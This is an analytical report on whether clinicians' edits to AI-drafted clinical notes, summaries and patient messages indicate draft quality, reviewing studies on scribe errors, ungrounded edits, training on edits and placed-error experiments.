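A chart reviewer knows only what the record contains, and a prescriber may have overridden an alert for a good reason that she never wrote down. Reviewers also need to look at accepted alerts, because a prescriber who follows a mistaken warning may withhold a drug the patient needs.

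For message drafts, the equivalent is to check the discarded drafts as well as the used ones. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,570 messages in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, using an automated checker instead of human reviewers. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts (8.4%). The checker found 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 discarded drafts (0.69 per draft).

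Clinicians tended to pass over the worse drafts. Used drafts were less likely than discarded ones to leave the patient's question partly unanswered (by 8.0 percentage points), lack empathy (4.0 points) or contain another patient's data (2.4 points). This is some of the best evidence that use is a signal of quality, although the checker makes mistakes and the two sets of drafts may have answered different kinds of messages.

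The same figures show that much besides errors affects the utilisation rate. Since 989 errors can affect at most 989 drafts, at least 449 of the discarded drafts had no error that the checker could find. Clinicians used at most 132 of the drafts that passed the check, or fewer than one in four. Even if every draft had been error-free, utilisation might have stayed well below half. The button press also doesn't show whether the 36 errors in the used drafts were sent, since clinicians can correct a draft before sending it.

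## What clinicians change in drafts, and why

Counting changed words doesn't distinguish a corrected dose from a reformatted paragraph, so someone has to read the edits. Researchers at UC Irvine have read the edits to scribe drafts and asked clinicians why they edit. A group with ties to the scribe vendor Abridge has sorted edits by whether the system had the information it needed to get the text right.

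### What the edits are about

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, a content analysis from UC Irvine, covers 200 notes that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties wrote with AI scribes from two vendors between September 2024 and August 2025. Eight coders applied 11 labels to the sample's 713 edit units (groups of edited sentences). A unit could get several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

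| Subject of the edit | Share of units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% | Deleting "EEG not done" |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "One pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra becomes "500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Adding an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
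| Social circumstances | 17.8% | Adding "lives with spouse" |
| Name, age or other personal details | 8.8% | Correcting a misspelled name |
| Everyday or medical wording | 7.2% | "Pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "Right arm" becomes "R arm" |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Courtesy and tone | 3.1% | Adding that it was a pleasure to see the patient |

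The coders applied 1,340 labels, of which 1,206 (90%) concern clinical content, but the list of labels favours that result. Seven of the 11 available labels describe clinical subjects, and none describes moving, shortening or reformatting text, although the researchers saw clinicians do all three. Deleting a true but unimportant symptom, for example, still counts as a symptom edit. A clinical label therefore shows what the changed text was about, but the draft may have been correct.

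Simple vocabulary swaps seem to be rare. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, the most frequent swaps, such as "therapy" to "treatment", make no clinical difference, and clinicians changed "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" in ten of 71,173 sections.

The coders in the content analysis often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

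kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The average over all 28 pairs of coders was 0.568, which the researchers call moderate. If kappa was the same for every label, a second coder would have marked about 69% of the medication edits that the first one marked, and 59% of the certainty edits. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion.

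Some labels are hard to tell apart. The researchers give changing "pain" to "myalgia" as an example of a wording change, but myalgia means muscle pain, so the edit also makes the symptom more specific. The large gap between clinical content and style is therefore more trustworthy than the small one between medication and diagnosis.

Some changes could clearly matter to a patient. Clinicians corrected the side of the body, the type of sedation and the frequency of a drug. One replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, with a suspected drug rash, consistent with a negative test panel. Other changes mostly added detail. A hand surgeon replaced general remarks with measurements for individual fingers and named the planned operation. The researchers had no recordings, so they could not tell whether the surgeon had said those measurements aloud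 and the scribe had missed them. They also did not check whether the drafts or the edits were clinically correct.

Every note in the sample had at least one edited section, so the table can't include errors that nobody noticed. Suppose a scribe gets 100 doses wrong and leaves out 100 symptoms, and clinicians correct 90 of the doses but add only 30 of the missing symptoms. Someone who saw only the edits would conclude that the scribe makes three times as many dosing errors as omissions. Something like this probably happens in practice, since O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

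### The reasons clinicians give

The same UC Irvine group then interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe, half of them in primary care and half in subspecialties such as rheumatology and neurology. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* sorts their reasons into four groups:

| Reason for editing | Primary care (of 15) | Subspecialties (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
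| Correct errors of fact, transcription or speaker | 11 | 6 |
| Add the detail that the specialty needs | 12 | 13 |
| Meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 12 | 13 |
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 13 | 13 |

Fewer clinicians mentioned correcting errors than any other reason for editing. But the counts don't show how many edits each reason accounts for, and a clinician may correct mistakes every day without thinking to mention it. The interviewers also showed participants example edits based on patterns from the content analysis, which may explain why most participants recognised most of the reasons. Nearly all participants (27 of 30) had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so the interviews provide little evidence about clinicians who gave it up. Two participants checked the researchers' interpretations, and their initials match those of two co-authors.

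**Errors.** Clinicians described misheard drug names, including chemotherapy drugs, and statements that the scribe attributed to the wrong person. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of a chemotherapy order after a nurse came into the room to talk about a different patient. A better scribe could avoid most of these mistakes, because the recording contains the correct information.

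**Specialty detail.** Rheumatologists wanted the note to state whether disease activity was low, moderate or high, and other clinicians recorded which symptoms the patient had denied. Some of this came up in the conversation, but the scribe left it out. A psychiatric clinician also described inferring what patients mean from what they say, which is a judgement that a transcript can't supply.

**Billing and insurance.** A neurosurgeon explained that insurers approve some operations only if the note documents a certain number of weeks of physical therapy or other conservative treatment. An oncology clinician said that billing for a consent discussion requires far more detail than anyone would naturally give a patient. An accurate record of that conversation would still need editing before the hospital could bill for it.

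Clinicians shortened long paragraphs and removed details that were already elsewhere in the record. Some had to copy the plan piece by piece because their record system splits it by diagnosis, while the scribe writes it as continuous text. These edits result from a mismatch between the two products, and a more accurate transcript would not prevent them.

Clinicians also changed how they spoke during visits to reduce editing afterwards. When a patient pointed at a rash, one clinician would say aloud that it was on the right arm. Others narrated the physical examination or went through the plan for each problem at the end of the visit. The drafts then needed fewer additions, although the software was the same. A hospital's edit rate can therefore fall because the drafts have improved, even if the vendor's product has not.

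The researchers warn that clinicians who use more medical terms to help the scribe could confuse patients with limited health literacy or limited English.

### Adding and removing doubt

Several interviewees complained that drafts turned a possibility into a fact. One said that drafts recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician had stated explicitly that the tests were meant to confirm it. Clinicians also had legal reasons for sounding less certain. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", to protect themselves in case the diagnosis later proved wrong. An edit from "due to" to "likely due to" may correct an overstatement, protect the physician, or do both, and the edited text doesn't show which.

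Zhou and colleagues measured these changes with a list of 536 hedging terms. They classed 386 as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381 in the sentences they reworded. The rewording made the text less certain overall in 3,440 note sections and more certain in 2,516. The most common swap was "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times.

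Clinicians probably do tend to make drafts more tentative, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, but the counts exaggerate the change because the reworded passages also got longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Hedging terms per 100 words rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0. The word list has eight times as many terms for uncertainty as for certainty, so almost any added text makes a section look less certain.

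The list also includes "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt about a diagnosis, and changing "or" to "if" was the second most common swap. The comparison excludes sentences that clinicians deleted outright, so it doesn't show whether the final notes as a whole were more tentative than the drafts.

On average, dermatologists and rheumatologists made the reworded text less certain, while endocrinologists and urologists made it more certain. If a vendor made all its drafts more cautious, as some interviewees recommended, it might save dermatologists some edits and create new ones for endocrinologists.

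### Information the system never had

The interviews suggest that many edits draw on knowledge that was never in the recording. Jeong and colleagues tried to count these edits in their set of 30,000 visits. They separate clinical edits from changes of format and style, and "global" edits, which most clinicians would make, from "personal" ones. They also ask whether the system's inputs explain each clinical edit. If the patient said 50 micrograms and the draft has 500, correcting the dose is a grounded edit. Adding a laboratory result that nobody mentioned during the visit is an ungrounded edit, even though the result is real. The three distinctions overlap only partly. For example, removing unnecessary detail or changing the certainty of a statement is a clinical edit, but it can be a matter of personal taste.

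The estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit comes from multiplying two figures. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 encounters by hand and judged the flag correct in 80% of them. The product is 45.6%.

Twenty encounters are too few for a precise estimate. If 16 of 20 flags were right, the true share could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also assumes that the model missed no ungrounded edits in the notes it did not flag, so the true figure could be higher. A note counts if it has even one ungrounded edit, so the share of all edits that are ungrounded may be far below 45%.

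All six researchers have ties to Abridge. Five list the company as an affiliation, including two who did the work as interns and one who also works at Johns Hopkins University. The sixth, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, thanks Abridge for supporting his lab's research. A scribe vendor benefits if its customers stop treating every edit as a product fault, and outsiders can't check the estimate because the notes are proprietary. The UC Irvine interviews make it plausible that ungrounded edits are common, but they don't support any particular percentage.

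### Training a model on edits

Jeong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether edits can teach a model to write better drafts. Vendors have a reason to try this, since clinicians produce corrected examples every day at no extra cost. The danger is that the model also learns from ungrounded edits. If physicians keep adding potassium results that were not in the model's input, it may learn that a good summary contains a potassium result and make one up for the next patient.

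No public collection of real drafts and edits exists, so the researchers built a partly artificial one from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from the notes written before discharge. A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then simulated the editing by revising the drafts to match the content and style of the clinicians' original summaries. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

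GPT-5.5 also classified each edit, and the researchers reversed those they did not want the models to learn from. They trained each model on three versions of the edited summaries: one with all the edits, one without the ungrounded edits, and one without the ungrounded and personal edits. For Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three models, the results for the first two versions were:

| Training data | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims that the patient's notes supported | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
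|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like clinicians' summaries but raised the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 25%. Removing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all the gain in overlap and held unsupported claims to 12%. These summaries also doubled in length, from 109 words to 220, so the model made many more statements with almost the same reliability. The other two models also became less faithful to the notes after training on all the edits, and filtering largely prevented this.

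Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays without knowing which model had written them. In eight of the ten, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. After the researchers removed ungrounded edits from the training data, the trained model was at least as good as the original in nine.

Removing the personal edits as well gave mixed results, with five summaries better supported than the original model's and four worse. The classification of edits may partly explain this, since GPT-5.5 agreed with nurse practitioners on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. It did better on whether an edit was grounded, matching clinicians' earlier judgements 75% to 80% of the time.

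Training on summaries that clinicians wrote themselves also made the models less faithful to the notes, so the problem doesn't depend on the simulated editing. Clinicians know things about their patients that the notes don't contain, and a model trained to imitate their writing learns to add details that it has no source for.

Some details may look ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks the notes that would support them. The results may not apply to larger models or to visit notes written from a recording. The main findings were largely unchanged when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 for the filtering.

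A hospital that judges its scribe by edits could mistake a less truthful model for a better one. In the experiment, training on all the edits made the model's summaries include more of what clinicians would have written, so clinicians would have had fewer gaps to fill. If they failed to notice the invented details, the edit rate would fall even though the drafts had become less truthful.

### Sorting edits before counting them

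Ungrounded edits set a minimum edit rate. Physicians edited 85% of the notes for which Taylor and colleagues had edit data. If 45.6% of those edited notes contained an ungrounded edit, physicians would still have changed about 39% of all notes even if the scribe had used its inputs perfectly and matched every physician's style. The two figures come from different health systems, and the estimate for ungrounded edits covers only the assessment and plan, so the real minimum could be higher or lower. But a manager who sets a target of 20%, for example, may be asking for an edit rate that no scribe working from a recording alone can achieve.

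The floor depends on what information the system receives. Most scribes have no direct access to the patient's chart. If a vendor connects its scribe to the chart, leaving out a laboratory result recorded there becomes an omission by the model, and adding the result becomes a grounded edit. Ungrounded edits are still useful to a hospital because they show which information clinicians keep having to supply, even though they aren't evidence that the model handled its inputs badly. The hospital can ask the vendor to give the scribe access to that information.

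Most edits change clinical content, which is the better reason to keep analysing them. Suppose a clinic's physicians make 1,000 edits in January, of which 400 correct clinical content using information from the visit, 300 add outside information and 300 change style. In June they make 950 edits, of which 200 are corrections, 375 add outside information and 375 change style. The total has fallen by only 5%, but corrections have halved. Better drafts could explain that, and so could less careful checking, so the clinic would have a reason to review a sample of notes.

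To sort edits this way, a reviewer needs the transcript as well as the draft and the final text, because only the transcript can show whether the scribe missed something or never had it. The UC Irvine coders did not have transcripts, and some systems delete them soon after the visit. A hospital that wants to separate corrections from outside information has to keep transcripts for at least a sample of visits, with the patients' consent and for long enough to review them.

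## Whether less editing goes with better documents

Even carefully sorted edits reflect only what the reviewing clinician noticed, so someone else has to judge the text to find out whether lightly edited documents are better. Few researchers have compared editing with an independent judgement. The most informative comparison is by Small and colleagues, who ran it at NYU Langone while preparing to introduce an AI tool that summarises hospital stays.

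### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

The researchers studied the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that tells the next doctor why the patient came in, what treatment they had and how they were when they left. NYU's clinicians add to it during the stay and are supposed to tidy it up by discharge. The researchers randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions of four to eight days from December 2023. For each one, they took the clinicians' summary and generated another with a tool in Epic's record system that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

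Ten residents, doctors still training in internal medicine, volunteered to edit the summaries. For each patient, a resident read the record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each version. The versions came in random order, and the resident did not know who or what had written them. The residents aimed to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (invented or wrong statements), a standard the researchers call the 4Cs.

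| Average per summary | AI-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Percentage of characters changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the two edited versions of each summary, also without knowing their origin. Two attendings judged each pair, for a total of 200 evaluations. On each of the 4Cs, they could rate either version slightly or significantly better. The researchers scored these ratings as 5 or 10 points, positive if the AI version was rated better and negative if the physician's was.

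The edited AI summaries scored higher than the physicians' versions on completeness (+3.00) and lower on freedom from invented content (−0.98). The differences in conciseness (−1.02) and cohesion (+0.70) could easily be due to chance. The gap in invented content was no larger than the one in conciseness, but it was statistically significant because the ratings varied less. On invented content, the attending saw no difference in 129 of the 200 evaluations, favored the physician's version in 52, and favored the AI version in 19.

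The four scores add up to +1.70 on a scale from −40 to +40, and Small and colleagues report no significant difference overall. The sum weights omissions and inventions equally, so here a gain in completeness offset a loss in accuracy. For a doctor who takes over the patient, a false statement may be worse than an omission, because it is usually less likely to prompt a phone call.

### Better drafts or missed errors

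Small and colleagues conclude that the AI summaries were of higher quality than the physicians'. They reason that residents who edit towards a fixed standard change a text less if it starts closer to that standard. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI summaries, and the attendings rated the edited versions about equal, so by this reasoning the AI summaries started closer.

The figures for added text support part of this argument. Residents removed about as much text from the AI summaries as from the physicians', but added 45% less. People add text mainly when something is missing, so the smaller additions suggest that the AI summaries omitted less. The attendings, who had not seen the editing, also rated the AI versions more complete.

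They differ on invented content, because every false statement that a resident missed made the AI summary look better. The residents had little time to find false statements. Reading 282 words at a typical adult's speed takes about 70 seconds, leaving less than two minutes to check the statements against the record and rewrite the text. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft visit note.

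The attendings traced many of the invented statements to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The tool could not process a whole record at once, so it summarised the notes, combined those summaries by day, and then described the differences between days. This could easily change the order of events. A resident would have to look up dates to notice, because a sentence can read just as smoothly with the events in the wrong order.

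Most of the inventions seem to have been minor. In 43 of the 52 evaluations that favoured the physician's version on this point, the attending called it only slightly better. Nobody assessed whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient. Small and colleagues call the result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors than they do now. They list automation bias among the possible causes and acknowledge that the three-minute limit may have inflated the number of errors.

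Both readings can be right, because the AI summaries could have had fewer omissions but more invented details than the physicians' summaries. Two other reasons for the lower edit rate have little to do with either.

Residents changed an average of 617 characters in each AI summary and 782 in each physician summary, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with equal numbers of changes, the AI summaries would have had a lower percentage changed because they were longer. The number of changes that gave the physician summaries a rate of 44.8% would give a text 25% longer a rate of about 36%, which is roughly two-thirds of the way to the AI summaries' 31.5%. This is only an approximation, because the physician summaries varied much more in length, and expanding a very short one counts as a large change.

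The researchers spent six weeks adjusting the AI tool's instructions so that its summaries would meet the 4Cs, while the physicians had written theirs during ordinary care. Residents then edited both towards the 4Cs, which favored the AI summaries. That advantage is legitimate, but it means their lower edit rate partly reflects how well they matched one hospital's definition of quality.

### What the NYU design can decide

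Both versions described the same patients, so the AI did not get easier cases. Residents weren't told which version was which, so an AI label could not have led them to edit less, although some may have recognised the style. The study is therefore good evidence that residents given three minutes change a smaller share of an AI summary than of a physician's.

The study can't show that the AI drafts contained fewer errors, because nobody rated them before the residents edited them. Suppose the edited summaries contained 20 invented statements per 100. The drafts might have contained 25, with residents catching a fifth, or 80, with residents catching three-quarters. The attendings would have seen the same final texts either way. If they had also rated the unedited drafts, the researchers could have measured the effect of the editing.

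The comparison also uses averages for two groups of summaries, so it doesn't show whether the individual summaries that residents edited least were the best ones. The UC Davis records give some reason for doubt, since ear, nose and throat specialists there edited four times as heavily as family physicians but gave their drafts the same median quality score.

The overall tie is also uncertain. If the 200 evaluations were independent, the average difference could plausibly be from about −0.3 to +3.7 points out of 40. They aren't, because two attendings judged each pair, so the true range is wider. The two gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the question.

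Since 2023, models have become able to read much longer records, so the summaries of summaries are no longer necessary. NYU and Epic have added links from each fact in a draft to the note it came from. Both changes should reduce the errors that residents missed. The links may also make checking faster, which could raise the edit rate and improve the final text.

### Edits that other physicians did not value

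*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* includes the before-and-after ratings that the NYU study lacks. The researchers, who work for Google's parent company Alphabet, had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor had the same text consultation three times, once each with the AI system, a primary care physician with only a few years' experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. After each consultation, the interviewer drafted a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

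Twenty experienced primary care physicians then acted as supervisors. They could read the transcript, edit any part of the note or message, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. They did not know whether a person or the AI had written the draft, and the researchers asked them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Nineteen other physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

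The panel rated the AI system's diagnoses as better after the supervisors' edits in only 4 of 60 scenarios, and as worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in human drafts more often, in 12 scenarios when physicians wrote the draft and in 10 when nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. Editing made notes more complete, particularly the human ones, but did not clearly improve their readability or accuracy. In the AI's treatment plans, edits tended to improve the follow-up advice and worsen the choice of tests. The panel also judged that supervisors had not edited the AI's patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

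Supervisors saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections, so a hospital that counted these edits would have concluded that its reviewers were busy and conscientious. Judging by the panel's ratings, it would have been wrong to assume that all this editing made the notes better. By the same logic, less editing of this kind would not necessarily have made them worse.

The edits may still have been useful despite this result. The researchers found that supervisors consistently corrected confabulations, and many added advice on when to seek more urgent care. Either change may have done little to raise a note's score on the rating forms. Many other edits shortened the AI's long notes, for example by cutting its justification for the diagnosis. A supervisor may see such a cut as an improvement, while a rater who wants to follow the reasoning may give the note a lower score.

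Chance probably explains some of the difference between the AI and human drafts. The AI's diagnoses started with higher ratings, so they had more room to fall, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time. The supervisors also had no training in the task, and some edited for billing, which the panel did not rate. With 60 simulated text chats, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

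The two groups of physicians had the same transcripts but often disagreed about the edits, so the number of edits can be a noisy measure of quality even when every reviewer is careful.

### Audits of scribes examine drafts

Ambient scribes have had more independent checking than hospital summaries, but mostly of drafts that clinicians had not yet edited. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations were 57 recorded with British GPs and actors, 45 American outpatient visits, and 40 that the researchers wrote, many with deliberate traps. No clinician edited or signed any of the notes.

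An AI model searched each note twelve times for possible errors and proposed 13,678, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the research team confirmed 20 of a sample of 21, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12.

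A clinician could easily sign a note containing some of the surviving errors. Two scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, the draft listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another draft halved the paracetamol dose that the clinician had specified.

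The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checker is. The researchers reviewed the same suspected errors in 115 of the notes again, this time asking a model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues do not claim that either figure is the true rate. Both clinicians also accepted as genuine all 13 rejected errors mixed into their samples. This suggests that the original standard was stricter than theirs, though people asked to check a list of suspected errors may tend to agree with it.

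This makes it hard to judge whether an edit rate is too high or too low. Physicians at UC Davis edited 85% of the notes that had edit data. If about 28% of drafts need correcting, physicians edited most of those notes for some other reason. If 96.5% do, they signed some notes unchanged that needed correcting. The scribes and visits were different, so the comparison is only an illustration, but a hospital checking its edit rate against an audit will face the same problem.

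Fox and colleagues compare their results with earlier audits. Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes by playing them simulated visits, and Reddy and colleagues compared 11 scribes with human note-takers in the study that TechTarget described.

| Audit | Visits | Text examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 11 scripted, two scribes | Drafts | Omissions were 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's |
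| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated, five scribes | Drafts | Omissions were 76% of errors |
| Reddy and colleagues | Five staged, 11 scribes | Drafts | Raters scored AI notes below human notes on every measure |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 real, one scribe | Drafts | 18% of notes had an accidental omission |
| Fox and colleagues | 142 recorded or written, three scribes | Drafts | 31.3% of notes had a confirmed error, and 15.4% an omission |

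None of the five studies examined signed notes, so they measure how many errors reach the clinician, not how many reach the record. This difference also matters for regulation. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and that classification relies on the review. Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step is to study which errors clinicians catch before signing.

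In one cited comparison, a scribe vendor had the same AI-written notes checked by an automated reviewer and by clinicians working unaided. The automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes and the clinicians in 6.2%. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, so the difference doesn't show how many errors the clinicians missed, but they probably missed some.

In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter that was not peer reviewed, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should trace errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later referrals, orders and summaries, and check whether anyone corrects them. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness and the physician signs the note, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list, and other AI tools may then summarise it.

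### The dictation study often cited for human review

The best evidence that review removes errors comes from speech recognition, an older technology. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) found that the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review. O´Kane and colleagues cite this result in support of human review.

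The researchers examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers also carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared their transcript with the note at every stage. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or legal proceedings.

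| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Review clearly worked, but the transcriptionists accounted for most of the improvement. They reduced the clinically significant errors by 427, or 91%, and the physicians reduced them by another 20. O'Kane and colleagues mention only the first and last percentages, so a reader could easily credit the whole fall to the kind of review that clinicians give an AI draft. Most users of ambient scribes have no transcriptionist, so the physician is the only person who checks the text.

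The physicians still roughly halved the significant errors that reached them. They might catch a larger share on their own, because here they knew that a professional had already corrected the text and could reasonably read it less closely. They might also catch a smaller share in an AI draft, because speech-recognition errors were often nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", while a language model's mistakes are usually plausible. Experiments that place known errors in AI drafts measure more directly how many errors reviewers catch.

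Some physicians seem to have barely read their notes before signing them. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note listed a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". If physicians can sign a note with these marks in the middle of a sentence, they can presumably also sign one with a plausible but wrong dose.

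A useful review can also involve very little editing. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, the error rate fell only from 0.4 to 0.3 per 100 words, or about one correction for every 800 words, but the number of clinically significant errors fell by half. A hospital that measured the physicians' review by the number of corrections would have found very few, and might have concluded that the review was unnecessary.

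## Experiments with errors placed in drafts

The researchers who studied dictated notes had to transcribe 217 recordings themselves before they could tell which errors the physicians had missed. Researchers can avoid this work by putting the errors in themselves. A *placed error* is one that they insert into a draft on purpose, for example by changing a dose, before giving the draft to a clinician who doesn't know where it is. The clinician edits and sends the text, and the researchers check whether the error is still there. Then:

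catch rate = placed errors corrected ÷ placed errors shown to reviewers

A hospital's log of corrections gives only the product *pd*, but in an experiment the researchers choose *p*, so they can work out *d*. They also need to include drafts without errors, because reviewers who saw only flawed drafts would soon expect an error in each one.

### Twenty physicians and four flawed replies

Biro and colleagues, who had also tested two scribes with scripted visits, used this approach for message drafts. They published the results in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts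 contained a significant error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only five physicians dealt with the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average.

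Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits. The table combines this range with the catch rate to estimate what happened in the 80 reviews of flawed drafts (20 physicians times four drafts each). It uses the middle of the range, so the first two rows could each be off by about four reviews.

| Outcome | Reviews out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent without any edit | 32 | 40% |
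| Edited, but the error stayed | 21 | 27% |
| Error corrected | 27 | 33% |

Physicians edited about 48 of these drafts but corrected the error in only 27. In the other 21, they changed something else, perhaps the greeting or the length, and sent the error anyway. A hospital that took any edit as a sign of careful checking would think physicians had carefully checked 60% of the flawed drafts, nearly twice the share they corrected.

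These figures also give a rough value for *s*, the share of drafts that clinicians edit for other reasons. Physicians edit a flawed draft if they catch the error or want to change something else, so 0.60 = *d* + *s*(1 − *d*). With *d* at one-third, *s* is 0.40. If the physicians also edited 40% of the 14 sound drafts, they edited about 44% of all 18. If the four errors had not been there, they would have edited 40%. If they had caught all four, they would have edited about 53%. Patients would have been protected in both cases, even though the edit rate would have fallen in the first and risen in the second.

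The physicians did not notice how much they were missing. After the task, 90% called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use. Since only one of the 20 had sent four correct replies, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a reply with a significant error. A hospital that surveys its clinicians about draft safety could get equally reassuring answers while they miss errors.

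The one-third catch rate is imprecise. If the 80 reviews were independent, the true rate for these four errors could plausibly be from 23% to 44%, but reviews by the same physician probably aren't independent. Four errors are too few to represent all the mistakes a system can make. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. A physician who hadn't heard that the vaccination guidance had changed would have given outdated advice either way. It is harder to believe that 15 of 20 would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without a draft.

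### Replies that follow the draft

An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians' replies with and without a draft but did not place errors in the drafts. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first wrote their own replies to invented questions from cancer patients, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they considered them acceptable to send.

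The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The oncologists' own replies were more likely than the drafts to tell patients to come in for an examination or to say what the clinician would do next. The drafts were more likely to contain general education, advice on self-care and a plan in case things got worse. The edited replies had a mix of content close to the drafts' and clearly different from that of the oncologists' own replies.

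Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias and *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They warn that physicians may be adopting the model's assessment when they mean only to borrow its wording. But oncologists may also have found the extra educational content useful and kept it because they no longer had to type it.

Agreement between oncologists on the content of replies rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. This rise is also hard to interpret, because people who edit the same draft end up with similar replies whether or not the draft is right. The oncologists judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 evaluations (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, as the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts did in the later simulation.

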